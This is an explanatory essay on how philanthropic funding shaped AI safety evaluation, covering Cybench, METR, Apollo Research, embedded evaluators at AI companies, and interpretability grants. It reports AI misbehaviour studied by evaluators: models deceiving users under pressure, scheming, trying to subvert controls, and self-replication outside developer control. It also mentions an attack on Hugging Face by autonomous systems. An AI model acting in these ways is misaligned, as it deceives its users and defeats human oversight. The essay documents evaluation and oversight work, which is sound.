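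Comparable work existed without the call. InterCode-CTF, a set of tasks from a contest for high-school students, dates from 2023. A data set of university-level tasks from New York University appeared at about the same time as Cybench. The UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI also had contest-based tests, but other researchers could not run them. Cybench added professional-level tasks that anyone could use. Without the grant, researchers would probably still have tested models for hacking ability, but a public test of this difficulty would plausibly have arrived later.

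In February 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used two benchmarks it had funded through the call, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, covers biology research skills such as designing experimental protocols and interpreting tables and figures. Stanford Law School also lists both institutes and Anthropic as users of Cybench.

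Two governments used the benchmark within six months, which is good evidence that it met a need but weaker evidence that their testing depended on the grant. The British institute already had its own hacking tasks and would presumably have used them anyway. Without the grant, though, it would have lacked a shared test whose results outsiders could try to reproduce.

### Did the calls risk speeding up AI?

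Benchmarks that exist only because of the funding can do harm as well as good. A good benchmark shows developers where their agents fail, and impressive scores may attract investment. Cotra expected the calls to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. If the technology was advancing quickly, better measurements could persuade sceptics of this and let governments or companies require precautions once models reached a certain level.

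Before launching the calls, Cotra surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. She wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step, the most optimistic may take it even though most of the others think it harmful. She therefore asked whether the calls would be good or bad overall, rather than whether they would speed up AI, which she already expected.

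Thirty people answered, a response rate of 64 percent. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 liking the plan and 11 feeling torn. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents 25 to 18.

The result is fairly strong evidence that Cotra was not acting against the views of most of her colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about whether they were right. She chose whom to ask, and at least two of those who replied, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, worked at Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who answered "no idea", thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give people a false sense of security. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said much depended on how much the grants would fund research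 on more capable agents. He thought that a $5 million training run would be bad and that projects under $1 million would probably be good.

The following July, a forum user raised much the same concern about two actual grants. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) objected that the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was an open-source agent for writing software.

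Open Philanthropy had anticipated part of this objection. Max Nadeau, a staff member, told applicants at the webinar that building a benchmark would take some work on agents but that most of the effort should go into measurement. The two are hard to separate, because a low score means little unless the agent is reasonably good. The Cybench team tried four agent designs. With three attempts at each task, a more flexible command line raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5 to 20 percent but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5 to 10 percent. The researchers published their code and acknowledged that it might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents.

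Someone replying to defun argued that a funder can tell whether a benchmark has been delivered, which makes it harder for grantees to divert the money to other research. Another defence is that Neubig and Narasimhan would have gone on building agents anyway, so the grants can have sped up that work only slightly. But they had also been building benchmarks before the call, so by the same reasoning the grants may have made little difference to that work too. Open Philanthropy cannot easily use this defence and still claim full credit for the benchmarks.

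### Who else might have paid

In 2024 Anthropic issued its own call for outside groups to develop evaluations. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* described demand for good safety tests as "outpacing the supply". The company was particularly interested in tests for hacking, biological and other weapons, and models that act autonomously. These priorities overlapped with Open Philanthropy's, and both funders wanted tasks hard enough to challenge human experts.

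The two calls differed in whose decisions the tests would inform. Open Philanthropy hoped to help experts with opposing views agree about the near future. Anthropic wanted tests for the safety levels in its own policy, which determine what precautions it must take with a model. Its staff would advise grantees directly, which an outside funder could not easily match. Anthropic also sought software that would let subject experts write tests without coding, and trials with thousands of participants to measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic's announcement did not include a budget.

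Anthropic also put more emphasis on secrecy. It wanted hacking challenges without public solutions, since a model may have seen a published solution during training. It complained that existing tests were often too simple or had answers online. Cybench drew on contests whose organizers had published detailed solutions. It used recent tasks to limit this problem, but that protection weakens as companies train new models on newer data. If companies had paid for most of the early benchmarks, more of them would probably have been private, which might have made them more reliable for the companies that owned them but less useful to everyone else.

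Other funders were also appearing. The UK institute put out a request for evaluations, METR offered bounties for tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum had a $10 million fund. Dangerous-capability benchmarks would therefore very likely have been funded without Open Philanthropy. But its $25 million in about eight months was large compared with these efforts, and much of it went to universities that publish their work. The call probably increased the number of public benchmarks and brought some of them forward, but the case that it created this kind of research is weak.

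### The 2025 call and the problem of saturation

By February 2025 Open Philanthropy thought that evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play. Many companies had promised to take precautions if their models reached certain levels of ability, and those promises depend on accurate tests. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million in a new call for proposals, with applications due by April 1, according to the call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*.

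The funder identified three problems in the field. Existing benchmarks were too easy and covered too few of the most serious risks. Researchers did not understand how a model's abilities change with its size or with improvements that developers make after its main training. Outside evaluators had too little access to the models, and tighter security at the companies was likely to reduce that access further.

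The 2023 call had covered skills such as accounting, but under the new call, benchmarks had to address a plausible route to global catastrophe, such as automated AI research, hacking or the ability to undermine human oversight. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that would challenge the world's best experts and take them days. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Cybench did not meet this standard, because a model could solve its contest problems without being able to discover the most valuable unknown flaws in real software.

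A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong proposals for benchmarks had arrived, but that obvious gaps remained in outside access and the science of evaluation. This suggests that a call works best when researchers already know how to do the work it describes. By 2025 they had plenty of benchmarks to imitate, but far fewer examples to follow for work such as letting an outsider test a company's system without seeing its secrets. The 2021 strand on measuring risks may have suffered from the same lack of examples.

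Two of the grants that followed date from June 2025. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3,390,000 over three years to Dawn Song's group for another benchmark, this one testing every stage of a cyberattack. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* records $1,922,145 over two years to Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had also received money from the 2021 RFP. His grant addresses the weak science of evaluation by funding measurements of ability that depend less on superficial features such as a model's writing style.

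Models were already catching up with the tests from the first call. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to tell them apart or measure further progress. By the time of the 2025 call, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories. By early 2026, Anthropic regarded Cybench as saturated because its Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the tasks. BountyBench, a later Stanford benchmark, uses real software with known flaws. Stanford AI Lab reported that the best agents could already repair about 90 percent of them and exploit up to 67.5 percent.

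The timing of a grant matters more when a benchmark saturates quickly. The top score on Cybench rose from 17.5 percent to nearly 100 percent in about 18 months. If a similar public test would have appeared a year later without Open Philanthropy's money, the grant accounts for most of the time in which the test could be used to measure how fast models were improving.

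## Would METR and Apollo Research exist without philanthropic money?

A benchmark is only useful if somebody runs it on new models, ideally before their developers release them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, both small organizations, became the best-known outside groups doing this. METR mainly measures what AI agents can do without human help, and Apollo studies whether models deceive the people who build and use them.

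Donors paid most of the early costs of METR and Apollo Research, but Apollo depended on them more. Before METR received its first large award, its team had tested GPT-4 and proposed a kind of safety policy that several companies adopted. Apollo relied on a start-up grant from Open Philanthropy, though its founders were prepared to seek private investment if donations ran short.

### METR before its first large award

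In 2022 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started an evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI. The team, known as ARC Evals, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could earn money, rent computers and copy themselves onto those computers, since a model with all these abilities might survive outside its developer's control. ARC Evals published its results in March 2023, within days of GPT-4's release.

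That September, ARC Evals set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company decides in advance which abilities would require stronger precautions and tests its models for them. Anthropic published its own policy the same month. By February 2025, eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Updates*.

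The team left ARC in December 2023 and became METR, an independent nonprofit. Its first large award came ten months later from the Audacious Project, a funding program based at TED, the conference organization. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the award gave about $38 million to Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, and that METR's share was about $17 million. METR was to test whether AI systems can act autonomously, while RAND focused on how people might misuse them.

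METR calls this its first "institutional-scale" funding, which makes the award a useful date to compare its work against.

| Date | Work or funding |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Results for GPT-4 and Claude |
| September 2023 | Proposal for responsible scaling policies |
| December 2023 | Independence from ARC; bounties for hard agent tasks |
| August and September 2024 | Results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview |
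| October 2024 | About $17 million through the Audacious Project |
| March 2025 | Study of how long a task AI agents can complete |
| Early 2026 | Risk assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| August 2026 | About $71 million in new commitments over six months |
| October 2026 | Six staff working inside Anthropic |

The award came too late to explain METR's founding, its first tests or its policy proposal. It could have contributed to METR's best-known result, the March 2025 study. Researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months for six years. But the study was probably well under way when the money arrived, since METR had been paying outsiders for suitable tasks since December 2023 and was recruiting engineers to build harder ones in May 2024.

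METR published more often after the award. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three reports on particular models from the 19 months before the award and six from the six months after it. Some of this increase must have had other causes. Two of the three earlier reports appeared in August and September 2024, so the pace was already rising, and companies were releasing new models more often. A small nonprofit also needs time to hire and train staff after an award. The money is more likely to explain METR's size in 2025 and 2026 than its output in the first few months.

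Philanthropists had also supported the team before 2024, but on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy recorded two general-support grants to ARC, one of $265,000 and one of $1.25 million in November 2022. ARC also received a grant from FTX's foundation, but later returned it. Because ARC also did theoretical research, the evaluations team received at most $1.515 million from the two Open Philanthropy grants. That is less than a tenth of METR's Audacious money, and the work that made METR's name cost much less than what followed.

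An unusually large share of the Audacious money may still have been new funding for AI safety as a whole. The scheme's funders include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, and its other 2024 awards supported work on school meals, forensic anthropology and the Great Barrier Reef, among other causes. If the scheme had rejected Canary, most of that money would presumably have gone to causes like these. When SFF rejects an evaluator, by contrast, much of the money probably goes to another AI safety group.

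### METR's donors and its rules on company money

METR's named supporters now include the Audacious Project, the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives money through SFF, and through Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool gifts from several donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

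Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, is not on this list. Its money may still have reached METR, since the list ends with "many others" and does not identify the pooled funds' own donors. If Open Philanthropy did stay away, the list does not explain why. Cotra's marriage to Christiano had kept ARC Evals out of the 2023 benchmark call, but extending that explanation to every later decision would be a guess.

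Open Philanthropy did support METR's partner, RAND. A database entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a grant of $10 million over three years for Canary, awarded in September 2025. Cotra has since joined METR's technical staff.

METR has never accepted payment from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models for evaluations and its own research. Its rule on donations from the companies' employees has become stricter. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR was open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies.

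The rule costs METR a good deal of money, because many of the people best placed to give to an AI evaluator work for the companies it evaluates. Those companies also compete for its staff. In the earlier appeal, METR described hiring as the main limit on its research and said that fundraising limited hiring to some degree because companies' pay was rising so fast. Donors therefore paid for salaries and made it possible for METR to refuse the most obvious alternative source of funding.

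By 2026 METR no longer looked short of donors. In August it announced that it had raised $71 million in commitments over six months, about four times its share of the Audacious award. This was a month before the leading companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. One would expect this fundraising if donors were responding to METR's results, but it is weak evidence about the early years, when METR had few results to show.

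### Apollo's start-up money

Apollo's founders had research ideas and a track record before they started the organization in May 2023. It began with seven staff, several of whom had worked together before. Marius Hobbhahn, its chief executive, had trained in MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. Lee Sharkey, who led the interpretability work, had studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features people can often interpret. Tristan Hume, an Anthropic employee, wrote that research by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work in this area.

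Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo disclosed most of its other early income in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, its application for more funding through Manifund, a website where selected individuals, called regrantors, decide how to spend a budget supplied by donors. Apollo reported about $500,000 from SFF, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and less than $200,000 from other sources. Hume and Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic and had been Hobbhahn's mentor, then decided to give another $300,000 between them.

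Open Philanthropy supplied more than 60 percent of the roughly $2.5 million. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each technical employee, including computing and overheads, so Open Philanthropy's grant could cover seven or eight people for a year, and the remaining $1 million or so could cover five. Based on these figures, Apollo could have opened without Open Philanthropy, but with a smaller team and little prospect of hiring.

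That calculation assumes the other donors would have given the same amounts. They might have given more to fill the gap, or taken Open Philanthropy's refusal as a bad sign. In the Manifund discussion, Austin Chen, who helped run the site, said he had heard almost universal praise for Apollo and expected SFF and others to give it more. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors, could not understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF had not funded Apollo fully. Apollo replied that its popularity was part of the problem, because several funders had assumed somebody else would cover its costs.

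An applicant that is popular with donors therefore cannot necessarily replace one donor with another. If each donor holds back because it expects the others to pay, the first to commit may have a large effect, even though any of the others could have afforded the grant.

In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Apollo's founders also wrote that they were "heavily bottlenecked by funding" and were considering becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Whether they would try to sell audits or interpretability tools depended partly on how much philanthropists gave. They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, because an evaluator that needs paying customers has a reason to please them.

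This is the closest thing to a direct statement of what would have happened to Apollo without the grants, and it suggests that they affected what kind of organization Apollo became more than whether it existed. It is limited evidence, because start-ups often have fallback plans that would have failed, and few companies were buying tests for deception in 2023. Apollo Research (2024) reports only two commercial contracts in its first year, compared with seven philanthropic sources.

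The grants clearly helped Apollo move faster. It grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. By November 2023, five months after the Open Philanthropy grant, it had built a demonstration for the British government's AI Safety Summit, showing a language model under pressure deceiving the person it was working for. If Apollo had spent those months looking for customers, it might well have missed the summit. Limited money also slowed its hiring. Some candidates it wanted took industry jobs because Apollo could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly.

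Without Apollo, many of its researchers would probably have done AI safety research elsewhere. Abramovitch thought that several of the team could have worked at leading AI companies, and Hubinger worried that Apollo might be drawing people away from safety teams that had better access to models. Counting all of Apollo's staff would therefore overestimate what the grants added to AI safety research. The grants had a much larger effect on the number of people testing models from outside the companies, which is a fairer measure.

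### From interpretability to scheming

Apollo first planned to combine behavioural tests with interpretability. In the behavioural tests, researchers would put a model in a situation where deception would give it an advantage and record what it did. Interpretability would let them look for signs of deception inside the model, which matters because a sufficiently capable model might behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested. The founders thought interpretability was not yet ready for the most advanced models, so they set up a separate team to improve it.

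In its first year, that team published an improved way to train sparse autoencoders, but a more ambitious attempt to find the important parts of a network gave mostly negative results. Apollo concluded that it had moved to large models too early. It had also kept its interpretability work private for six months because it feared helping developers build more capable models, and it lost useful criticism as a result.

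Behavioural testing attracted customers sooner. The UK institute contracted Apollo to help build tests for deception, and OpenAI had Apollo look for weaknesses in a service that lets customers retrain models. In late 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release. Apollo found that several leading models were capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal that their developers or users do not share.

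Open Philanthropy's description of Apollo changed too. In its 2023 grant, it described Apollo as an organization focusing on interpretability and detecting deception. When it gave another $2,178,700 in 2024, it listed capability evaluations first and interpretability second. Because the money was general support, the new wording probably reflected changes in Apollo's work rather than direction from Open Philanthropy.

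Apollo was still interested in interpretability in 2024. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) said that most research on the subject followed the same directions as the AI companies' own, and that Apollo wanted to become a less correlated alternative. Apollo was looking for a large funder to support this. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) listed teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. The update gives no reason. Apollo may have lacked money for the plan, but disappointing results or stronger demand for its other work would also explain the change.

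Apollo's first research priority is now to study how training produces scheming, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Behavioural evaluations are its second. Its monitoring team has also built a product, Watcher, that lets a company's security staff follow the company's coding agents and block unwanted actions.

Apollo's income has been more mixed than METR's. In 2024 it came from foundations, individual donors and commercial contracts with governments and AI companies. Its US foundation gained nonprofit status late that year, and Apollo planned to leave Rethink Priorities, the charity that had handled its money, in early 2025. The 2026 update does not state Apollo's legal form, so the foundation may not be its only legal entity today. Watcher resembles the sort of business the founders considered in 2023, though donations gave them three years to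 build a reputation first.

### What donors could not buy

With funding alone, an evaluator can test public models without the developer's involvement, as METR did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, but it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported such tests since GPT-4, and no grant obliged it to start doing so.

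A developer that consents to an evaluation may also limit it tightly. For a September 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. More staff would have helped Apollo use those days better, but a bigger grant would not have given it more time with the model.

METR recognised these limits early. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anyone. Whether it would conduct audits in future depended on whether companies would give it access, whether governments would use outsiders instead of their own staff, and how well METR could hire. Donors could help directly only with hiring.

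Funders could not easily have found other founders either. Barnes knew from the inside how a leading company developed its models, and ARC Evals got access to GPT-4 while it was still a small team within another nonprofit. When Hubinger assessed Apollo in 2023, its access to advanced models was one of his two main reservations. Apollo gained that access within about a year, probably both because companies wanted outside testers and because its research was good. Five years earlier, an evaluator funded by the same grants would have had very little to test.

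The grants may have increased company demand for outside testing. ARC Evals showed what an outside test looked like and proposed policies that depend on testing, which gave companies both an example and a reason to ask for more. This makes it hard to treat demand as a separate cause that would have been as strong without METR.

### A public alternative in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government was prepared to fund this kind of work in the same period. Its initial £100 million, then worth about $125 million, was about 80 times Open Philanthropy's first grant to Apollo and seven times METR's share of the Audacious award. The government announced the money within weeks of ARC Evals' GPT-4 results, before Apollo existed or METR was independent.

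The institute soon did much of the same work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and a company called Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Without METR and Apollo, somebody outside OpenAI would still very likely have tested that model.

Philanthropic money gave outside testing of AI models a head start and supported a different kind of tester, but it is hard to argue that philanthropists created such testing. ARC Evals began roughly a year before the British money arrived, and in that time it ran its first tests and did the early work behind its policy proposal. A reasonable guess is that, without the donations, evaluations as a whole would have been delayed by one to two years. That is a long time in this field, since a delay of 18 months would have moved the first reports on GPT-4 to late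 2024, when the model was no longer OpenAI's best.

The comparison is imperfect because the institute used organizations that donors had paid for. It hired Apollo in its first year, partners with METR and now helps fund it. Without Apollo and METR, the institute would have had to develop more of its own tests or find other contractors, and would probably have started more slowly. But its payments show that public money could have kept both groups going once it arrived, so philanthropy mattered most to them before then.

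A government tester also answers to ministers, who can change its priorities or keep its findings secret on national security grounds. METR and Apollo can criticise governments as well as companies, and anyone can read what they publish. If the institute had been the only outside tester, the public would probably have learned less from about the same number of tests.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

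In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Apollo were obvious candidates because both already had staff, methods and working relationships with the companies. Years of donations had prepared them to accept the companies' offer.

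METR's team at Anthropic started first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on October 15 and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. The six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can remove sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

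The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

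Readers can see what METR concluded but cannot check much of its reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement. METR's refusal of company money therefore matters more now than it did when METR published tests that others could repeat.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

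Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

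OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

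Other critics agreed, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

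A more basic objection is that an evaluator can refuse a company's money and still not be independent of it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that some of those employees have desks in the shared research centre where METR works. Gyges argued that such conflicts would probably require METR to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

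Donors can help METR grow. It now lists more than 25 technical staff, and the $71 million should pay for many more. Donors can do little about friendships in a field whose members have trained together and moved between the same few employers. They also can't stop Anthropic from ending its arrangement with METR, which only a law or a binding contract would prevent. METR could end the arrangement too, without losing any income from Anthropic, and this gives it some leverage over the terms.

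## Did funders or AI laboratories set the direction of interpretability research?

Outside evaluators need an AI company's permission to test an unreleased model, but they can design their own tests. Outside interpretability researchers were less independent, because the best-known work in their field came from inside the companies. In 2024, Apollo was still complaining that most research followed the companies' directions. Open Philanthropy could have encouraged other directions when it first advertised money for interpretability in 2021, but the description of what it would fund came from Chris Olah, who was leading interpretability research at Anthropic.

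AI companies supplied most of the ideas that shaped the field up to 2025. Philanthropists had more influence over who else could work on those ideas. One of the groups they funded was among the first to doubt the companies' ideas.

### What Olah asked for

Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals had four parts: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful. Olah wrote the text for the interpretability part, *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the call, posted it under their own names so that Olah would not have to answer comments on it.

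Olah was most concerned about failures that nobody thinks to test for. A model might behave well in training and then do something harmful in a new situation. Programmers catch unexpected faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code, but a neural network has no readable code. Olah compared its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to the low-level instructions of a compiled program. He wanted to translate them into algorithms that a person could check.

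Proposals had to be about standard, widely used networks, and their methods had to be able to find algorithms the researchers had not guessed in advance. Olah preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a looser account of all of it, but the method also had to offer a plausible route to understanding the whole model, given enough human effort. These conditions ruled out much of what academics then called interpretability, such as highlighting the parts of a photograph that most affected a classifier's answer.

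The field was a long way from this goal. Researchers had explained about 30 percent of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the best-understood network. The largest circuit they had worked out contained about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 175 billion.

Another obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the network looks biased. An auditor can conclude much less if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron to cars and waterfalls. Olah suggested that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The call invited researchers to find a way of "unfolding" such a network into one where each neuron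 has a single meaning.

It is fairly clear from this text that Open Philanthropy chose interpretability as one of its four topics and that Olah made most of the choices after that. Jacob Steinhardt had written the text on measuring risks in the same way, but he worked at a university, whereas Olah's company, Anthropic, was about to publish on several of the questions in the call. Olah asked about a kind of circuit found in transformers, the design behind most language models, and Anthropic analysed such circuits in a December 2021 paper. Its study of superposition followed in September 2022. Olah also proposed comparing the internals of two models to find what had changed between them, and Anthropic published a method for this in 2024.

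Open Philanthropy got an agenda from Olah, the field's leading researcher, and probably few others could have written one as specific. He was also open to other approaches that met the conditions. Still, the call was better suited to research that extended Anthropic's programme than to research that competed with it.

### What the academics did with the grants

Open Philanthropy listed six recipients of interpretability funding in April 2022. Four were academics: David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Roger Grosse at Toronto. The other two, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, were listed without an institution. A later version of the list omits MacDiarmid and Wang and adds Surya Ganguli of Stanford.

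The total for all four topics changed too, from $14,459,002 in April 2022 to $15,700,072 after an update in March 2024, and then to $16.6 million after later additions. The first increase, of $1.24 million, probably reflects grants to Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger, three academics who appear only on the later list. That list also omits four people named on the earlier one, all without an institution. Open Philanthropy may have stopped naming individuals, since cancelling a grant would have lowered the total.

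Neither list gives amounts for each person. At the April 2022 average of about $600,000, interpretability's share would be roughly $3.6 million. It was probably no more than $6 million, because each proposal had a cap of $1 million.

Bau's work fits the call best, but he had started it before the award. His early work with colleagues matched neurons to visual concepts, and by 2020 they had shown how to rewrite a single rule in an image-generating network. In February 2022, two months before the award, Bau's group released a study of how GPT models store facts, one of the questions Olah had singled out.

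The researchers gave a model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal representation of the subject, so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject. By changing the weights there, they could make a model behave as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

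Open Philanthropy had published the call just over three months before this study appeared. The call may have encouraged Bau to finish the study, but the method came from his earlier work on images. After the award, his group learned to edit thousands of facts at once. Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant to Northeastern, of $562,128 over two years, for Bau's work on large language models. The US National Science Foundation later committed $9 million to a project Bau leads that gives academics access to the internals of large models. A government funder was therefore willing to support him on a larger scale, though by then he had several more years of results.

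Fong changed direction least. Before the award, Fong was known for methods that find which part of an image a classifier relies on. Afterwards, Fong and colleagues showed that explanations of image classifiers in terms of concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", can vary with the data used to produce them. This was useful criticism of interpretability methods, but very different from reverse-engineering a language model.

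Grosse's work changed more. He had been best known for faster ways to train neural networks, including a 2015 method for approximating how a network's parameters interact. In August 2023 he and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of that approximation to estimate which training documents had most influenced the answers of language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The grant may have helped interest Grosse in safety, but Anthropic supplied models of a size that a university could not easily have provided.

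These three careers are weak evidence that the call created new research directions. Bau was already moving towards the call's subject, Fong largely kept to her own subject, and Grosse could not have produced his most relevant result without a company. The money could still have paid for students and computing that produced more papers. It also helped prepare people for jobs at companies. Grosse, MacDiarmid and Samuel Bowman, who had received a grant for work on human feedback, all later worked at Anthropic.

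### What the companies were doing

Anthropic's 2022 study showed how superposition could work, using networks small enough to draw. In the simplest example, a network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. It compressed an input x to Wx, where W is a grid of weights with two rows and five columns, and reconstructed the input as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b is an offset that the network learns.

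When features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and discarded the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 31 percent of its strength to the output for each neighbour, which the offset can cancel. Errors arise mainly when two features are active at once, which seldom happens if both are rare.

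The study gave researchers a reason to look for features in combinations of neurons, and they were soon using sparse autoencoders to do so. It also shows how much a company could do without a grant or a very large model. Academics could have run the same experiment, as the call had invited them to, but Anthropic's team published first.

By 2025 Anthropic's advantage was much larger. In the circuit-tracing work that followed Claude's reasoning from Dallas to Austin, its researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from features that people can often interpret. They then graphed which features had influenced which others on a particular prompt, and checked the graph with interventions such as swapping Texas for California. They estimated that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders could apply it to models with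 public weights, but only Anthropic could apply it to Claude.

The main paper has more than two dozen authors, a rough indication of the effort involved. At the $200,000 a year that Apollo budgeted for a technical employee, a team of 24 would cost nearly $5 million a year, and AI companies pay considerably more. Open Philanthropy's 2022 interpretability grants probably totaled less than that and had to last up to two years.

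Some of Anthropic's money came from investors with ties to philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested early, and FTX, whose founders were behind the Future Fund, invested in 2022. These investors may have made it easier for the company to start with a large safety team. But they bought shares and did not commission interpretability research, so it would be a stretch to say philanthropy paid for that research.

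Companies also had reasons besides safety to do this work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability could help where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and could help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences. A company might therefore have invested in interpretability even if philanthropists had no interest in it.

Google DeepMind built the other prominent company team, under Neel Nanda, who had previously worked with Olah at Anthropic. The team later moved away from the goal Olah had set in 2021. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A month later, Amodei called for more work on interpretability and predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Outside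 researchers were no longer getting the same direction from the two leading company teams.

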